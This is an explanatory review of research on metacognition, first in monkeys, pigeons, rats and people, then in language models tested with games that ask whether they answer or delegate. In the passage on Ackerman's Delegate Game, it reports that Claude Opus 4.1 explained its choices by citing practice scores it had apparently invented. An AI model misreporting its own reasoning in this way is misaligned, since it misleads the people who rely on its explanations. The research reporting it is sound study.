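Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before it appeared on the screen, which rules out response competition and hesitation over the answers. It doesn't rule out that the monkeys had learned which choice earned more reward, because what remained of their memory could still guide the choice. Jozefowiez and colleagues covered this case by treating a memory as an impression that becomes less precise with time.

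The first simulation failed to reproduce the behavior of Hampton's monkeys, which declined the test more often as the delay grew. The simulated animal also declined more often at first, but then less often at longer delays. A very imprecise memory can seem to point clearly to the wrong picture, and an animal that doesn't take the delay into account will trust that memory and take the test.

The model matched the main pattern once Jozefowiez and colleagues let the simulated animal learn separate payoffs for different delays. It then learns that even a clear impression is a poor guide after a long wait. Hampton's monkeys had completed only 100 trials with the new delays, but they could have generalised from their extensive practice with two others. When the delays varied, one monkey declined more often after long waits but was no more accurate on the tests it chose. Jozefowiez and colleagues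 infer that this monkey was responding only to the length of the delay. They suggest the same explanation for pigeons, which often decline more as a memory test gets harder but gain no accuracy by doing so.

Smith, Jackson and Church reply that Hampton's monkeys declined far more often when there had been no picture, even when the wait was the same length. This rules out the delay as the only cue. In their view, the monkeys "knew they did not know", but Crystal reports that the 2008 model predicts the result too. In that model, the pull towards declining is constant, and without a picture there is no memory to make any answer attractive, so the monkey declines.

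An onlooker would also have known that a monkey couldn't pass a test on a picture it had never seen. The accuracy advantage at a fixed delay is better evidence of private information, because neither the delay nor the absence of a picture can produce it. It suggests that the monkey's choice depended on how good its memory was on that trial. The choice alone doesn't show whether the monkey also represented this as a fact about its memory.

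Hampton allows that a private signal could control behaviour by the same rules as a light or a tone. A monkey could learn by ordinary association to decline whenever it detects that a memory is weak. If we had evidence that the monkey learned this from rewards, we would know how it came to use the signal, but not whether the signal was about a picture or about the monkey's own memory.

### What transfer to a new task rules out

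If an animal has learned to avoid particular tones or durations, it should have to relearn which trials to decline when the task changes. If it declines the right trials immediately in a new task, it can't be relying on the rewards those stimuli used to bring.

How much this shows depends on how different the two tasks are. Jozefowiez and colleagues say their model could explain transfer between tasks that use the same kind of stimulus, since an animal can apply some of what it learned about one set of durations to others. They concede that the model may have difficulty explaining the betting monkeys' behavior, because a perceptual task and a memory task have little in common that the monkey can see or hear. But they add that even if their model failed, this wouldn't prove that monkeys have metacognition, because another model without metacognition might explain the behavior.

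That is correct, but any such model would need a signal that means the same thing in both tasks. Either a general estimate of success or the time taken to answer could be that signal. Kornell and colleagues' transfer result therefore makes learned avoidance of particular stimuli very unlikely, but doesn't help decide between an estimate of success and a habit of betting low after slow answers.

In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) looked more closely at response times in an opt-out test. Six monkeys saw five images in sequence, drawn at random from a set of 6,000. Two of the five then reappeared, and the monkeys had to pick the one that had come first. A correct answer earned two pellets, declining earned one, and an error earned none and was followed by a wait.

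The monkeys had more trouble remembering the order of two images that had appeared close together in the list, and they declined those tests more often. They were also more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take. Because this comparison combined tests of different difficulty, the monkeys could have gained that advantage by skipping the hard pairs. But the images were paired at random, so the monkeys could only tell from memory how far apart two images had been.

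The monkeys took an average of 1,565 milliseconds to decline and 1,367 milliseconds to accept. If slowness had caused them to decline the harder tests, they should also have been slower on those tests. Templer and colleagues found no reliable relationship between response time and the distance between the images, which counts against slowness as the explanation. But with only six monkeys, the researchers could have missed a small relationship. The result also doesn't show what the betting monkeys were doing.

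The monkeys could see the images while deciding whether to take the test, but they couldn't choose one until they had accepted. Templer and colleagues argue that this made direct competition between choosing an image and declining unlikely. Hampton had taken a stricter view of an earlier study by another researcher, in which the animals could also see the test materials while deciding. He doubted that those animals truly chose in advance.

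### What scrambled feedback rules out

Learning from payoffs requires some connection between a response and its result. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, tried to break that connection. They gave humans and monkeys a series of quite different tasks, withheld feedback until the end of each block of trials, and then delivered the results in a rearranged order, so it was hard to tell which response had earned which result. Both species still declined the most difficult trials.

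This shows that the monkeys did not need immediate feedback on each trial to learn which stimuli to avoid. The evidence is stronger when combined with transfer to new tasks, where the monkeys had to make sensible choices with little help from rewards.

However, scrambling feedback weakens the connection between a response and its result without removing it. Suppose an animal gets its results after every four trials and divides the total reward equally among its four responses. It is always right on easy trials and right half the time on hard ones, and its other three trials earn an average of 0.75 each. Answers on easy trials then get an average credit of (1 + 2.25)/4, or 0.81, and answers on hard trials get (0.5 + 2.25)/4, or 0.69. The difference is a quarter of what it would be with immediate feedback, but an animal could still learn from it over enough trials.

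Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, used a reinforcement learning model to challenge Couchman and colleagues' interpretation. In models like his, the simulated animal stores a strength for each response at each level of the stimulus and updates it according to the results. Answers to hard stimuli lead to many errors, so their strength stays low and declining becomes the stronger response. Crystal reports that Le Pelley's model reproduces the main patterns in the experiments of Couchman and colleagues, Hampton, and Foote and Crystal. The model applies to many designs, unlike the behavioural economic model, which Crystal considers closely tied to particular procedures.

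In Crystal's view, Le Pelley's model is valuable because it shows that metacognition isn't needed to produce these results. Deferred feedback therefore rules out a simple form of conditioning, but not every form of learning from rewards. Le Pelley did not intend the model as an ideal account of how animals learn.

Researchers have also removed the reward for declining, so that declining only brings the next trial. An animal then can't be declining because that response directly earned food. But declining can still benefit the animal if errors cause a long wait. Jozefowiez and colleagues point out that without some benefit, even a perfectly self-aware animal would have no reason to decline.

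### Tests without a history of rewards

Giving each animal only one trial is a more direct way to rule out learning during an experiment. *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys* reports such a test with 120 monkeys. Each watched a person appear to hide food in an apparatus with one or two tubes. Monkeys that had seen where the food went tended to search there. If something had blocked a monkey's view and the food could be in either of two places, the monkey tended to look first from a central position where it could check both.

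These monkeys had no chance to learn the task through repeated rewards. Response competition is harder to rule out, because a monkey that knows where the food is may go straight to it, while one that doesn't is free to look around. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) describes a test in which great apes checked more often when the reward was better, even when they had already seen where it was. Response competition predicts the opposite, because a better reward should make an informed ape go to the food faster and leave it less time to look.

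That result goes against response competition, but Subias and colleagues point out that apes may enjoy looking at attractive food. When checking took more effort, apes also checked less if they already knew where the food was, but kept checking at a high rate if they didn't. A habit of looking around until food appears would not easily explain this difference.

### What researchers now believe

Smith, Jackson and Church write that the debate over associative explanations "has largely evaporated" and that there is now a strong consensus that some animals share aspects of human metacognition. They also argue that a good fit from an associative model doesn't show that metacognition is absent, because such a model could fit the choices of a person who was plainly aware of being unsure.

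The behavioural economic model predicts that a rat will decline when a noise seems to last between 3.1 and 5.1 seconds. Someone who believes that rats monitor their own uncertainty could say that the rat declines because it feels unsure in that range. Both accounts predict the same choices, so the data can't show which is right.

But if the two accounts fit equally well, the choices don't support metacognition either. Jozefowiez and colleagues prefer the simpler account and argue that metacognition will remain unproven until someone builds a working model of it that explains the results better. Crystal also wants such a model and says that declaring a consensus won't resolve the dispute.

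In a 2009 review, Hampton concluded that mechanisms other than introspection could explain many of the experiments, but he later wrote that some animal metacognition appears to rely on introspection of private mental states (Hampton, 2019).

Subias and colleagues say researchers now generally agree that great apes and certain macaques can monitor and control their own thinking to some extent, and that simple associative learning can't fully explain the primates' behaviour. But they also say that no existing type of test rules out every other explanation, and they recommend giving the same species several types that each rule out different ones.

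The evidence on capuchin monkeys is still unclear, and researchers disagree about what such differences between species mean. Smith, Jackson and Church argue that if simple associative learning produced these choices, the results should vary less between species, since all of them can learn this way. But species also differ in which cues they notice. Jozefowiez and colleagues suggest that pigeons pay so much attention to the length of a delay that they ignore how well they remember the picture. Crystal adds that an animal's failure on one test doesn't show that it lacks the ability.

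Brain studies may help more than further opt-out tests. Subias and colleagues describe experiments on monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These monkeys could retain the relevant information but behave as if they didn't have it when judging their own performance. In the behavioural economic model, a single impression guides both the answer and the decision to decline. The model would need an additional mechanism if damage made a monkey's judgements of its answers less accurate but left the answers as accurate as before.

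## Is an estimate of one's chances knowledge about oneself?

If brain damage can impair a monkey's judgements of its answers without impairing the answers themselves, the two must come from partly separate processes. But the judgements could be about the monkey's own thinking, or only about how likely each response is to produce food. So even if no form of conditioning explained the opt-out experiments, an animal might estimate its chances of success accurately without knowing anything about its own mind.

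### The argument from risk

Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, defend this view. They accept that monkeys and many other animals make flexible, controlled decisions, so they don't rely on associative models. Their argument has four premises:

1. An animal choosing between actions represents each action, anticipates how it will probably turn out, and feels drawn to it or put off by it.
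2. On a hard trial, the animal anticipates that either answer may well bring a delay and no food, so declining appeals to it more.
3. What the animal anticipates is an event in the world, namely the food or the delay.
4. A process is metacognitive only if it represents one of the animal's own cognitive processes. Controlling or monitoring such a process isn't enough.

It follows that an animal can decline the right trials without metacognition.

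For the fourth premise, Carruthers and Williams would accept even a vague representation of a mental state. Similarly, a walker who sees a bear only as a dark shape in a forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" is thinking about the bear, even if she doesn't recognise it as one. But they do require a representation, and controlling a mental state isn't enough. They point out that attention controls perception, yet nobody concludes that attention is about perception.

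The third premise is easier to doubt, because the odds of getting food depend on how well the animal sees or remembers. *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, by Langland-Hassan, discusses the psychologist Josef Perner's reply that an animal that declines a trial may simply have judged it difficult. Difficulty depends on the subject, but a judgment of difficulty can still be about the trial, just as "this room is hot" is about the room even though whether it feels hot depends on the person.

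Carruthers and Williams extend the argument to Hampton's memory tests. A monkey that still has an image of the picture in mind expects to find the match and takes the test, while one that has lost the image expects to fail and declines. Success requires the monkey "to have a memory, not to monitor its memory".

Capuchin monkeys provide some evidence for the risk account. In early experiments they hardly ever declined to answer, though macaques did. But those tests had two possible answers, so a guess succeeded half the time. Suppose a capuchin values food at 1 and the delay after a wrong answer at −0.5. A guess between two answers is then worth 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, which is more than the 0 from declining. With six answers, a guess is worth 1/6 − 5/12 = −0.25, so declining is better. When researchers gave capuchins a six-answer version, the monkeys began to decline adaptively. Four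 years earlier, Carruthers and a colleague had suggested that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk.

The capuchin result doesn't exclude metacognition, since a monkey that noticed its own uncertainty would also have little reason to act on it when a wrong guess had little penalty. Evidence from people is more direct. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers predicted that people who have difficulty thinking about mental states would still decline hard trials sensibly, but would be worse at judging their own uncertainty. Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and others later gave autistic and non-autistic adults an opt-out task modelled on those used with animals, and a task that asked for explicit confidence judgements. The autistic adults did as well as the non-autistic adults on the opt-out task but worse on the confidence task. Within each group, the correlation between performance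 on the two tasks was nearly zero.

If both tasks drew on the same ability to monitor one's own mind, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other. But a noisy measure could hide that correlation. If stable differences between people accounted for only 20% of the variation in opt-out scores and 80% of the variation in confidence scores, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.2. Carruthers and Williams also concede that people might have two separate metacognitive abilities, though they see little reason to think so.

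### Has Carruthers set the bar unevenly?

Smith's group answered an earlier version of the argument in *Metacognition is prior* (Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, 2009). They objected that Carruthers treated behaviourist explanations as a decisive objection to studies of animal metacognition, but took studies of animal mindreading (working out what others see or want) at face value. The complaint had some force then, but it has less against the 2019 argument, which no longer relies on behaviourist explanations and applies the same account to people. People who take an opt-out test usually say they declined because they felt unsure. Carruthers and Williams reply that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour, so the uncertainty may have caused the choice without their being aware of it.

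Couchman and colleagues also cited capuchin monkeys, which readily learned to press a "middle" key for middling stimuli but almost never used a matched "uncertain" key. This suggested that declining to answer takes more than first-order learning, though the six-answer experiment has since weakened that argument.

Their remaining objection is harder to dismiss. Carruthers had proposed that some animals have a mental "gatekeeper" that holds back action when two competing plans are nearly equal in strength and makes the animal gather information. Couchman and colleagues point out that this mechanism assesses the output of other thinking and changes what the animal does as a result, which is what they mean by metacognition. Under the fourth premise, it counts as metacognition only if it also represents the plans. Both sides could therefore agree on how the mechanism works and still disagree about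 whether to call it metacognition.

In 2022 Carruthers and Williams made a partial concession. They distinguished model-based metacognition, which uses at least a simplified model of one's own mind, from model-free metacognition, which represents a mental state or process without such a model. They still held that the usual animal tests give no evidence of the model-based kind, but they accepted two proposed examples of the model-free kind and rejected two others.

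One example involves curiosity and failed searches of memory. In 2019 Carruthers and Williams treated curiosity as wholly first-order. On that view, a monkey that hasn't seen where the food went is in a state whose content is the question *where the food is*, and it looks around until it has an answer. They now hold that such states include a representation with the content *unknown*. The other example is mental effort. Humans and many other animals decide how hard to concentrate, and Carruthers and Williams think these decisions depend on a signal that represents how heavily the mind's executive resources are engaged. The signal varies by degree, as loudness does.

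A signal of effort differs from an estimate of success. Someone multiplying 47 by 36 in her head is working hard and will probably succeed, while someone asked for a stranger's middle name makes no effort and has almost no chance of getting it right. An agent could therefore have the kind of metacognition that Carruthers and Williams accept without estimating how likely it is to succeed.

### Monitoring without a concept of mind

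The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks the usual animal tests do reveal metacognition, but of a kind that needs no thoughts about thoughts, which she calls procedural metacognition in *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (2019). On this account, the brain picks up features of its own processing, such as how quickly an answer came or how many alternatives competed with it, and learns which ones tend to precede success. These features produce feelings such as confidence or doubt, which guide the animal's choice. The animal doesn't need to represent the feeling as a state of its mind.

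Proust draws on an experiment in which children aged about three and a half learned which object went with which animal, then rated their confidence on a scale of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't. But they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly, so their gaze contained information about their accuracy that was missing from their ratings.

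Adults' confidence also depends on how easily they process something. *Knowing Ourselves Together* (Heyes, Bang and colleagues, 2020) describes a face-memory test in which brighter photographs made people less accurate but more confident. This fits Proust's account, although people may also have learned that well-lit faces are usually easier to recognise.

Carruthers objects that procedural metacognition would be everywhere, because the brain constantly predicts and corrects its own movements. As Langland-Hassan remarks, even swatting a fly would then count as metacognition. Proust answers that those corrections happen automatically, whereas metacognitive cues produce conscious feelings that the agent can heed or ignore. This distinguishes doubt from motor control in animals that have feelings, but we can't apply the distinction to an artificial network without knowing whether it feels anything.

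Langland-Hassan suggests a compromise. The tests may well measure only a judgement that the task is hard, but such a judgement could still be part of self-knowledge. A creature with the concept of knowing could learn the rule "if a question is very difficult, believe that you don't know the answer", and so form a belief about itself from a fact about the question. The monkeys may be able to judge that a question is very difficult without going on to form the belief that they don't know the answer.

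Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, use a different criterion, under which information about an estimate's reliability counts as a metacognitive representation only if something uses it. For example, when someone sees a line, neurons in the visual cortex represent its length by their average firing rate, and the spread of their firing rates carries information about how reliable that estimate is. Shea and colleagues count the spread as a metacognitive representation if the brain uses it to decide how much weight to give the estimate.

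They call this system 1 metacognition. It is automatic, simple reinforcement learning could produce it, and most animals probably have it. System 2 metacognition relies on working memory and makes confidence available for speech and reasoning. Shea and colleagues think its main purpose is to let people share their confidence when they work together, and that it is probably unique to humans. Skilled typists show both systems. After a mistake, they type the next letter slightly more slowly and can also report the mistake, but different factors affect the slowing and the report.

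A finding by Smith and colleagues fits awkwardly with this division. Giving monkeys a second task that demanded attention disrupted their use of the uncertainty response, which shouldn't happen if the response is automatic. Carruthers explains this by saying that the monkeys rehearse possible actions in working memory and react to how each seems likely to turn out. If so, using the response takes deliberate control, but the monkey still doesn't need to represent its own mind.

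### Confidence as a statistic

Neuroscientists have tried to avoid the question of awareness by defining confidence mathematically. *A computational framework for the study of confidence in humans and animals* (Kepecs and Mainen, 2012) argues that researchers can study confidence through behaviour, without relying on self-report. It builds on experiments from *Neural correlates, computation and behavioural impact of decision confidence* (Kepecs, Uchida and colleagues, 2008), in which a rat smelled a mixture of two odours and went left or right depending on which one dominated.

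Let x be how strongly the mixture seems to lean towards the first odour, with 0 for an even mixture. Because the sense of smell is noisy, x varies even when the mixture is the same. The rat chooses by the sign of x, and its confidence is

c = P(choice is correct | x)

which rises with the distance of x from 0. Suppose an easy mixture has a true strength of 2, a hard one has a true strength of 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The average distance from 0 is then as follows.

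| Mixture | Accuracy | Distance when correct | Distance when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |
| Hard | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 |

The rat should be more confident about easy mixtures than hard ones when it chooses correctly, but less confident about them when it chooses wrongly. A misperception large enough to cause an error on an easy mixture is usually only just large enough, so the choice should seem difficult to the rat. A rat that had learned only how often each mixture was rewarded would be equally confident after right and wrong choices about the same mixture.

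Kepecs and colleagues found neurons with the predicted pattern in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes. According to Proust, the firing of about a fifth of the neurons there predicted whether the choice had been right. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2020), Masset, Ott and colleagues found that single neurons in this region represented confidence whether the rats were judging smells or sounds, which an estimate tied to particular odours could not do.

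The rats' behaviour also reflected their confidence. Food came some seconds after a correct choice, and meanwhile the rat could give up and start a new trial. Each second without food makes it less likely that any is coming. Suppose food for a correct choice arrives after a random delay averaging 5 seconds, with the same chance of arriving in each remaining second, and suppose the rat could earn one reward every 10 seconds by starting again. It should then leave when the chance that food is still coming drops to one half, after

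t = 5 × ln(c / (1 − c)) seconds.

A rat with a confidence of 0.9 should wait 11 seconds, and a rat with a confidence of 0.6 should wait only 2 seconds. Waiting time therefore gives researchers a graded measure of confidence on each trial, whereas an opt-out test gives only a yes or a no.

Proust takes the rat findings as evidence against first-order accounts, because the neurons tracked accuracy better than the average reward for each odour. This counts against an explanation based on learning about particular odours, but not against Carruthers and Williams, because the rats got food only when they chose correctly. Given what a rat has perceived on a given trial, its probability of being right equals its probability of being fed. *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans* describes waiting time as a direct reflection of expected reward. In its experiments, rats and people spent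 longer responding for an option that was rewarded more often, so better odds of reward alone can lengthen the wait.

### Switching off confidence

Inactivating the rats' orbitofrontal cortex disrupts the link between confidence and waiting but leaves their choices as accurate as before. Stolyarova, Rakhshan and colleagues found a similar separation in a visual task (*Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence*, 2019). Their rats judged whether a striped pattern hidden in noise was horizontal or vertical, and got 69%, 74% or 80% right depending on how clear the pattern was. They then waited for food or gave up. Correct choices earned food 70% of the time.

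The researchers used a drug to temporarily silence one of two brain regions. With the anterior cingulate cortex silenced, the rats waited about 3.5 seconds longer on average, and their waiting no longer depended on how clear the pattern had been. With the basolateral amygdala silenced, they waited about 4.6 seconds less, but still waited longer after clearer patterns. Neither treatment changed how accurately or quickly they chose. The amygdala result shows that a general change in patience looks different from a loss of the information that guides waiting.

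But that information may have been partly a surface cue. The rats could see how noisy an image was, so they may have learned to wait longer after clear ones. In the statistical model, confidence in wrong answers falls as the evidence gets clearer, but these rats waited longer after clear images even when they were wrong. On trials where the rats gave up, the correlation between waiting time and accuracy at a fixed level of clarity was only 0.19 for the two clearer levels and 0.02 for the noisiest. Silencing the anterior cingulate also weakened the trial-by-trial link between waiting and accuracy, but that link was already weak.

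These experiments are a problem for any model in which a single impression directly guides both the choice and the waiting, but much less of one for the risk account, which already has two stages. In that account, the animal perceives something, then appraises what each action is likely to bring. Damage to the second stage would leave a rat able to tell horizontal from vertical but unable to work out how long it was worth waiting for the food.

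### A network that knows the odds and nothing else

A system can estimate its chances accurately with very little knowledge about itself. Suppose a network plays a board game that always ends in a win or a loss, and its only input is the position on the board. One output chooses moves, and another, like the critics used in reinforcement learning, estimates the network's chance of winning. If the game is small enough, training on its own games could make this estimate exact, so that it is 0.8 in positions from which the network wins 80% of the time.

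The estimate reflects this network's own chances, not just the difficulty of the position, because a stronger player would win more often from the same position. But the network doesn't have to represent itself to make this estimate. It plays the same way in every game, so training can build the effects of how it plays into the value it gives each position.

Now suppose an engineer alters the program so that it makes a random move one turn in four. From a position where it used to win 80% of its games, it now wins 30%. The value output is still 0.8, because the board is the same. More training would bring the output down to 0.3 by correcting the values of positions, but the network still wouldn't represent the fact that the program sometimes moves at random.

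On Shea's view, the error signal used in training would be the better candidate for metacognition. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* explains that, on his account, the value is a single estimate of expected reward, and the error signal indicates that this estimate is inaccurate. The signal is therefore about a representation. But in the game program, the training software computes the signal, which is no longer present when the finished network plays.

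### Observations that would separate the positions

Carruthers and Williams propose a test in which volunteers search for information they need while either making explicit confidence judgements or doing an equally demanding task unrelated to their own minds. If searching is metacognitive, the confidence judgements should interfere with it more than the other task does. They predict no difference. The same design could test whether declining is metacognitive.

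Proust's account and the risk account make different predictions when trials differ in accuracy but not in how often they yield food. Suppose a rat is right on 95% of easy trials and 60% of hard ones, and researchers withhold food after 37% of its correct easy choices. Both kinds of trial now yield food about 60% of the time. After enough practice, a rat that tracks only the odds of food should wait equally long on both, while a signal that monitors accuracy should still differ between them. If silencing the anterior cingulate made rats lose their sensitivity to their own accuracy, but they still adjusted their waiting when a light indicated the odds of food, the region would be doing something more specific than estimating risk.

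Shea and colleagues' test is whether an animal can work out what one of its internal signals means. In animal experiments so far, a signal of high confidence may simply trigger reward-seeking. People can reverse how they use such a signal. Heyes and colleagues describe experiments in which true statements were hard to process and false ones easy, and participants came to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. An animal that made the same kind of reversal, and did so less well when a second task occupied its working memory, would be a candidate for system 2 metacognition.

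Another test, suggested by the game program, is to change the agent's competence but not the task. O'Neill (2025) describes metacognition as asking "what if" questions of a model of oneself, such as whether one would have seen a stimulus even if it had been absent. An agent with such a model could use new information about itself. Suppose a coding agent learns, before it starts the login repair, that it can now see only the first hundred lines of any file. If its success estimate falls immediately for repairs that depend on later lines but not for others, before it has any failures to learn from, a table of odds for each task can't explain the change.

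## How do language models do on tests modelled on animal research?

Language models, unlike animals, can describe their confidence, but their descriptions are weak evidence of what is happening inside them. Models learn from human writing that includes many descriptions of doubt, so a model can write "I'm not sure about this one" where a person would, whatever is happening in its own network. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), reports the view that apparent metacognition in these models is just a by-product of such imitation. Scoring a model's choices instead of its words avoids part of the problem.

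### Answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, built a test of this kind called the Delegate Game. Seventeen models first answered hard questions alone, which gave a record of what each one got right. The questions covered graduate-level science and obscure facts, both in multiple-choice and short-answer versions.

In the game, a model first sees 50 practice questions and an invented teammate's results on them. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between the two. The model should answer a question itself when its own chance of success is higher than the teammate's, so it needs to estimate that chance but never has to state it.

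Ackerman also let Claude Opus 4.1 explain its choices, and the explanations show why the game doesn't rely on them. Opus wrote that it had got 11 of the 50 practice questions right in one case where it delegated, and 32 right in another where it answered. It had invented both scores, apparently to fit its decisions.

A model could also do fairly well by passing on questions that merely look hard. To allow for this, Ackerman used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together when others are held constant. With a single surface cue, it is

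r = (r_DE − r_DC × r_EC) / √((1 − r_DC²)(1 − r_EC²))

where D is delegating a question, E is having got it wrong in the first test, and C is the cue. For example, suppose delegating and errors have a correlation of 0.4, and question length has a correlation of 0.5 with each. The partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.2, so half of the apparent self-knowledge came from length.

The cues included a question's topic, its length, the type of answer it called for and, for the science questions, how difficult people had rated it. For models whose output probabilities were available, Ackerman also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

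With these cues held constant, the highest correlation between delegating and earlier errors was 0.3. Many models had a correlation reliably above zero on at least one set of questions, but few did on all four. Newer models generally did better.

A correlation of 0.3 may be closer to the maximum than it seems, because a model can be confidently wrong. Suppose a model has high confidence on half the questions and gets 65% of them right, and has low confidence on the other half and gets 35% right. Even if it delegates exactly the low-confidence questions, the correlation between delegating and errors is only 0.3. The tested models' confidence was about this informative, separating right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75, compared with 0.65 in the example.

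Ackerman therefore also compared models' decisions to delegate with entropy, which measures how evenly a model had spread its probability over the possible answers in the first test. This comparison shows whether the model acts on its uncertainty, even if that uncertainty predicts its errors poorly. The correlation approached 0.5 for the best model.

Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as entropy did, and some of these cues were misleading. Several models delegated more when the answer was a number, although they did better than average on those questions. But when Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings generally depended more on surface cues and less on entropy than their choices in the game did.

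Response competition, one of Hampton's objections to the early animal studies, could apply here too. A model might delegate just because it has no strong tendency towards any one answer. In a further version of the test, models first chose only whether to answer or delegate, and were shown the question again if they chose to answer. The link with entropy became weaker but generally remained.

The controls do not account for how other models did on the same questions, so a model could delegate well just by judging which questions are hard for language models in general.

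### When training hides an ability

Some models almost never delegated, even to a teammate who had got every practice question right. OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering, and Ackerman suggests this bias may explain GPT-5's poor results. Training from human feedback may have made these models less likely to delegate, regardless of how well they can judge their chances of answering correctly.

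Suppose a model would get half the questions wrong, and it delegates 4% of all questions, each of which it would have got wrong. The correlation between delegating and errors is only about 0.20, even though every decision to delegate is correct. The model may be able to tell which of the other questions it will get wrong, but we can't learn this from the game if the model answers them anyway.

Delegating too much can also hide an ability. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, reports that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated far too often, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too rarely. Much the same pattern appeared when there was no teammate and models could pass instead, so they hadn't just misjudged the teammate. In the full study, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above what the better partner would have achieved alone. It did so on two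 sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

Kumaran and colleagues had the same problem when they let models decline multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of them, so they excluded it from their analysis. They had first measured each model's confidence without the option to decline, and in the other four models this confidence strongly predicted which questions the model would decline. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of the other factors they tested, such as the question's wording and how easily relevant information could be found. They also controlled for difficulty, measured as GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the answer choices in different orders.

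### Knowing what one is going to say

A person can be sure they know a name without being able to recall it. Similarly, a model might estimate its chance of being right without being able to anticipate its answer. Ackerman used the Second Chance Game, which the interim report introduced, to test whether models can anticipate their own answers.

The prompt contains a question from the first test, a message that the model's earlier answer was wrong, and an instruction to choose a different one. It doesn't include the earlier answer, so to be sure of changing it, the model has to work out what it would have said.

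Models change some answers whenever the wording of a prompt changes. Ackerman measured this by telling them instead that their response had been lost, then scored each model by

(change rate in the game − change rate after a lost response) / (1 − change rate after a lost response)

A model that changes 10% of its answers after a lost response and 40% in the game scores 0.30/0.90, or 0.33. A model that always changed its answer in the game would score 1. Many models scored above zero, and newer and larger ones tended to do better. Even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

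Ackerman considered three ways to get a positive score without anticipating the earlier answer:

- The model could guess at random. But on questions they had first got wrong, nearly all the models did better than chance.
- It could pick an implausible option. But when GPT-4o changed its answer to a factual question, it moved to its original second choice 73.1% of the time, compared with about a third by chance.
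- It could make its choices noisier. Grok 3 did spread its probability more evenly in the game, which fits this explanation, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o spread theirs less evenly.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both multiple-choice sets that none of these strategies could explain.

A fourth possibility is that the model infers only that the obvious answer was wrong. Suppose it gives one option a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3. If it is told that any sensible respondent got the question wrong, it should become less confident in the first option and may switch to the second. It would then appear to anticipate its own answer without having done so. Telling models that a different model's answer was wrong would help to separate these explanations.

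The models were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. That is odd if they were anticipating their answers, because a model should find it easiest to avoid an answer it was sure to give. A model with no idea which of four options it had chosen would still change its answer 75% of the time by guessing at random, but all the models changed theirs much less often.

Success in one game didn't predict success in the other. OpenAI's models did best in the Second Chance Game, but their reluctance to delegate hurt their performance in the Delegate Game. When delegating a short-answer question, Grok 3 sometimes volunteered the answer it would have given. In one case it named "Fenerbahçe Grundig", which was its original answer. Yet on the same sets of questions, it did no better in the Second Chance Game than after a lost response.

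### Models released in 2026

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 524 questions to 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In five of the six tasks, each model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main score was

(share of wrong answers withdrawn) − (share of right answers withdrawn)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39.4 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 scored 27.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept almost all its answers and scored −1.0. DeepSeek R1, an older model, withdrew more than 90% of its answers although nearly all of them were right. The most accurate models tended to be worse at choosing which answers to withdraw.

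These scores can depend on very few errors. Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.0 on one task, where it got only two of 88 questions wrong (97.7% accuracy). Without that task, its average would fall from 39.4 to 26.0. Cacioli also ran each model only once.

The sixth task resembled an opt-out test. Before answering, a model chose whether to respond directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli takes this as a sign that models can monitor their answers without using that ability to decide in advance what to attempt.

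However, these models had little reason to do anything else. Sonnet 4.6's score of 0.910 on 72 questions implies that it got about 65 right and 6 wrong. Asking for a hint on exactly those six would have raised its score by at most 0.042. Testing whether strong models decline the right questions requires questions that they often get wrong.

### Could another model have predicted it?

A language model has privileged access to something about itself if the model can predict it better than an outsider with the same external information. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains this with the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without looking at yourself, while other people must infer it from your face or what you say.

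Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, add that the outsider must use no more computation than the model does. Reporting a state can therefore still count as introspection if others would need a probe that takes more computation to find it. They compare a model that infers its own state from its output to a patient who correctly reports a fever after reading a thermometer that anyone else could have read.

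Researchers asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature, which controls how random their word choices are, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than other models judged it, and no better than chance.

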